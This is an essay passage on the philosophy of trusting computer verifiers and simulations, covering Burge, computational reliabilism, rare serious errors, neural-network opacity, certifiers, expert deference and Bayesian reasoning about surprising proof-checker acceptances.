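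Tyler Burge rejected the extra premise, that the computer is usually right, in 1998. He compared relying on a computer with relying on memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof uses a lemma she remembers proving. Her belief in the lemma rests on the proof she remembers, not on an argument that her memory is usually right and the lemma is therefore probably true. Burge held that people's entitlement to trust their own faculties extends to what a computer prints when it has done their reasoning for them, unless they have reason to think it has malfunctioned.

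People can have an entitlement without being able to explain it. A review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding* contrasts entitlement with justification, which a person has when she can cite good reasons. Someone with an entitlement need not even have the concepts of proof, evidence and reason. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* quotes Burge as writing that an entitlement "need not be fully conceptually accessible, even on reflection" to the person who has it.

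Burge's comparison suits some programs better than others. Appel and Haken's program checked each case as they would have, so in principle they could have explained at any moment what it was doing and why. Nobody could do this for a neural network that had learned to classify maps. Even if the network had never made a mistake, a mathematician who believed it would be relying on its record, not on reasoning that a machine had done for her. The comparison does suit a proof checker, because the checker applies the same rules that a careful human reader would. If a neural network finds a proof and a proof checker accepts it, a mathematician might be entitled to believe the theorem even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

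John Symons and Ramón Alvarado objected in 2019 to using Burge's idea to defend trust in computer simulations. They argued that science has stricter standards than ordinary life. A pedestrian can reasonably believe a stranger who tells her the time, but a scientist who reports the result of a simulation should be able to support it with evidence, good engineering and established theory. Large programs call for particular caution. Symons and Jack Horner had argued earlier that nobody could test every path through a typical program on any human timescale. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ paths, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years.

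Burge and his critics are partly answering different questions. Burge asks whether someone with no reason for doubt may believe what the computer prints, while Symons and Alvarado ask what scientists need before they rely on a result in their work. Lean users who have heard of the soundness bugs of 2026 have a reason for doubt, so they need evidence even on Burge's view.

### Computational reliabilism

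Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, take a position between these two. They start from the fact that nobody can follow all the steps of a large simulation, and they adapt reliabilism to deal with it. Their computational reliabilism has two stages:

1. A researcher's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She does not have to survey the steps.
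2. If she thinks that a particular method of checking the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons.

Ordinary reliabilism has only the first stage. Durán and Formanek add the second to explain why scientists put so much work into testing their programs. The second stage also brings back the regress objection, since each reason may depend on another method, and they admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

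They name four sources of evidence for reliability. Each has a counterpart for verifiers, and together they mix design with track record.

| Source | In a simulation | Counterpart for a verifier | Kind of ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements | Prove that the code follows the rules, then compare its verdicts with known answers | Design, then record |
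| Robustness analysis | See whether models with different structures give the same result | See whether verifiers with different designs give the same verdict | Both |
| History of successes and failures | Use techniques that worked in earlier simulations | Use a kernel design that worked in earlier proof assistants | The record of a design |
| Expert knowledge | Judge the assumptions and the range of believable results | Judge the specification and any verdict that looks wrong | Both |

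Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two models of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, the other populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model showed 5–10% more people affected, which its developers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement about timing is evidence because the models were built differently enough that a shared mistake was unlikely to explain it. Someone who knows nothing about their design can therefore learn little from this part of their record.

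Durán and Formanek argue that verification and validation are usually stronger evidence than expert opinion, but they do not try to measure how much any source contributes. A user can therefore learn from their list where to look for evidence, but not what to conclude if a verifier has an excellent record and a doubtful design. The user can combine those two grounds in one calculation by using the probability of perfection, but still has to supply the numbers.

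In *Beyond transparency* (2024), Durán extended the account to other algorithms, especially machine learning. He calls the evidence "reliability indicators" and says it can come from formal methods, performance measures, experts' skills and research cultures.

### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys doubted that a high success rate was enough reason to trust a program, as Durán (2025) reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect. One mistake would hardly change its success rate, but it could place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys thought that such a "statistically insignificant but serious error" could be enough for people to stop treating a program as a source of knowledge.

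One of Durán's examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4. The software had a good record, but most of that record came from Ariane 4, which flew differently. During the Ariane 5 flight, the software tried to convert a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed because the number was too large. The rocket left its course, and about 37 seconds after launch it began to break up and destroyed itself.

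Durán accepts that the objection is serious and thinks it threatens every account of how algorithms provide knowledge, not just reliabilism. He replies that people need not always give up on a program after a serious error. What they should do depends on what was wrong with their reasons for trusting it.

| Problem | Example | Durán's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None, only bad luck | A random fault spoils one run | Run the program again, and look for a deeper fault if the error recurs |
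| The indicator holds only in some conditions | A face-recognition program meets people wearing surgical masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program |
| The indicator is the wrong one | Researchers claimed that a network could recognise criminals by their faces, with about 95% accuracy but no theory of crime behind it | Switch to a better indicator when one is available |
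| An indicator is missing | A program counted prescriptions for a patient's pets as her own and flagged her for drug misuse | Let the relevant community debate the result and overrule it if necessary |

These remedies mostly begin after someone has noticed the error, but false acceptances are hard to notice, and rerunning a deterministic proof checker does not reveal them. Durán acknowledges that his conditions probably don't cover every case and that the last condition partly returns the judgement to people.

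How much a single error should matter also depends on why people trust the verifier. If they trust it because of a soundness proof, one false acceptance shows that the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong. The same error is little reason to change their minds if they trust the verifier because testers measured a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, since they should already expect an occasional false acceptance.

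The more serious an error would be, the lower the error rate a user can accept. Suppose a reliable check by hand costs £100, and using a wrong candidate would cost £1 million. Skipping the check saves money on average only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted candidates are wrong. If using a wrong candidate would cost £100 million, the limit is 1 in a million. A user who knows only that a verifier is "reliable" cannot tell whether it meets either limit.

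### Past success and neural networks

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that even a long record of success cannot by itself justify relying on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, partly because nobody has a list of all the failed attempts. A particular model's test results are better evidence, but Duede sees two problems with them.

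Training can produce many models that do equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, so users cannot tell from the test which one they have. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied, and together so common, that users will keep meeting kinds that were not in the test. Someone who understood how the model worked might be able to predict where it would fail, but scientists rarely understand neural networks well enough to do this.

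Duede contrasts neural networks with scientific instruments and computer simulations. People relied on mercury thermometers before they had a theory to explain them. Mercury expands in the same way each time it is heated, so people could rely on a thermometer once they had found the conditions in which it worked. With a computer simulation, scientists know which mathematical principles the program applies and when those principles hold. A neural network has no physical link like the thermometer's to the thing it describes, and its users do not know what principles it applies. Duede thinks scientists can still have good reasons to rely on neural networks, but that these reasons need a new kind of account.

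A trained network differs from a thermometer partly in degree. Both are fixed processes that give the same output again in the same conditions. But a thermometer responds mainly to temperature, so a few dozen readings can cover its whole range. The answers a language-model grader reads can differ in subject, length, wording and method, and no test can cover all the combinations. The grader's record is therefore useful only to someone with reason to think the tests covered the differences that matter. For a proof checker, that reason can come from its rules.

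Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a view on which a scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this arrangement, because nobody fully understands how it reaches its results. A mathematician who has never read Lean's kernel can rely on people who have, but the user of a language-model grader has no equivalent expert. The grader's developers can still take responsibility for how they tested it.

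### Reasons of the user's own

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism pays too little attention to the user. Their main example is KIARA, a project to develop robots that help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. When the robot's camera finds a door, its screen may show "door, 100%". A beginner could take this as meaning there is no doubt, while a developer who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person to form beliefs reliably and another unreliably, so Schmidt and Blatt assess the person and the machine together.

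Not knowing a tool's limits could be dangerous when a robot maps radiation. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. A police officer who did not know this might enter a room because the map looked clear. People who rely on Lean can make a similar mistake. Lean checks only the formal statement, and someone who doesn't know this may believe the title of the accompanying paper without asking who has read that statement.

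Schmidt and Blatt also hold that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when more is at stake. They use a well-known example in which a man sees a long queue at the bank on Friday afternoon, remembers that it opens on Saturdays, and decides to come back the next day. His memory seems good enough if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but he ought to check the opening hours if missing the deadline would be disastrous. Some philosophers reply that he knows the same thing in both cases and only has more reason to check in the second. On both views, he needs better evidence before he acts when the stakes are high.

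Most users cannot collect such evidence about an AI system themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent institutions, called certifiers, to do this for them and assess the system by public standards. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" that describes the system's main parts, the problems the developers expect and the precautions they have taken. Schmidt and Blatt argue that testing the system from the outside is not enough, because a certifier needs some knowledge of its inner workings to see where errors could come from. They take this point from Alvarado's 2024 criticism of computational reliabilism.

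A certifier can be wrong too, so the user still has to decide whether to trust it, but this may be easier than deciding whether to trust the verifier directly. She can find out whether a certifier publishes its methods, who pays it, and whether critics have found errors that it missed, even though she cannot judge a kernel's treatment of inductive types. Schmidt and Blatt think trust in certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable unless people are free to expose the certifiers' failures.

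The user also needs to know less than the certifier. To rely on an accepted Lean proof, she needs to know only that old versions of Lean can accept false proofs, which version and which other checkers accepted the proof, and that a competent person has compared the formal statement with the theorem. She does not have to understand how the July bugs worked. If she doesn't know these basic facts, there may still be grounds for trusting the proof, but she cannot tell whether they apply to her case.

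### Adopting a verifier's opinion

Someone who trusts a source completely on some subject should let her own opinion follow its opinion. Philosophers make this exact with the idea of an expert function. A person treats a source as an expert if, on learning that it gives a claim probability x, she gives the claim probability x as well:

P(claim | the expert's probability for the claim is x) = x

For example, someone with no other information about tomorrow's weather might treat a good forecaster as an expert. When the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, that person becomes 70% confident of rain.

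The rule of adopting an expert's probabilities causes a problem when the expert is unsure of his own opinions. Suppose he gives rain a probability of 60%, but is only 80% sure that this is his real level of confidence. A follower who learns his probabilities is now certain that he gives rain 60%. If she adopted all of his probabilities, she would have to be only 80% sure of that, even though she had just learned it.

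Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein and colleagues proposed a weaker principle in *Deference Done Better* (2021), which they call Total Trust. It applies to every quantity that the expert can estimate and every number t:

the follower's estimate, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

The estimate for a claim is a probability. If a person totally trusts an expert and learns that the expert is at least 90% confident in a claim, she must be at least 90% confident too, but she may be 97% confident. Dorst and colleagues show that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when, for any decision, she would be at least as willing to use the expert's opinions as her own.

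Few users should trust a verifier for every decision. A proof checker's "accept" is not a probability that a user could adopt. A language-model grader may print "95%", but that figure may be accurate only for a certain mix of right and wrong answers. If it is accurate when half the answers are right, the same evidence supports a probability of only about 16% when 1% are right.

Users also know things that a verifier does not take into account, such as how long mathematicians have searched for a counterexample. The philosopher Ned Hall suggested in 2004 that someone who has information an expert lacks should defer to the opinion the expert would have with that information. Most verifiers cannot provide such an opinion, so the user has to combine the verdict with her own knowledge.

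### When the verdict is surprising

Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier accepts every right claim and 1 in 10,000 wrong ones. It accepts a claim that a user thought had a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Among a million such claims, it would accept the one right claim and about 100 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the accepted claim still has only about a 1% chance of being right.

| Chance that the claim is right before the check | Chance after the verifier accepts it |
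|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

If the claim was less likely to be right than the verifier was to accept it wrongly, the user should doubt the verifier before she believes the claim. David Hume gave similar advice in 1748, when he wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

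A surprising acceptance can also change the user's opinion of the verifier. Suppose she was 99% sure that the verifier was perfect and thought that a faulty one would accept 1% of wrong claims, which gives the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000 wrong claims accepted. After the verifier accepts the one-in-a-million claim, she should be about 99% sure that it is faulty.

Some unlikely results don't deserve this suspicion. The eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price pointed out that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, however unlikely that result was beforehand. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number once in 10,000 draws. A misprint could produce any of the other numbers, so it is very unlikely to produce this particular one, and the report is still 99.99% likely to be right. The same reasoning applies to a program that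 calculates a long sum, but not to a verifier that only accepts or rejects, because every false acceptance of a claim looks the same as a correct one.

In formal mathematics, the user should usually suspect the statement first, because proofs of misstated conjectures can easily make up most of the accepted proofs. Reading the statement is also much easier than looking for a bug in the kernel.

If the statement is right, a second verifier with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the chance that the claim is right from 1% to 99%. Sometimes the user can test the claim more directly. If a program reports that a map needs five colours, the user can try to colour it with four. When Lean accepted the Collatz "disproof", readers were right to suspect the proof before giving up the conjecture.

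To believe a one-in-a-million claim on a single verdict, a user needs a verifier with a false acceptance rate far below one in a million. A verifier's design can sometimes support a rate that low, though its track record rarely can. Forty rounds of Freivalds's check accept a wrong matrix product less than once in a trillion times, which is more than enough if the program and the computer work correctly. But if a fault in either has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the check accept a wrong product, a one-in-a-million claim that passes has only about a 1% chance of being right.
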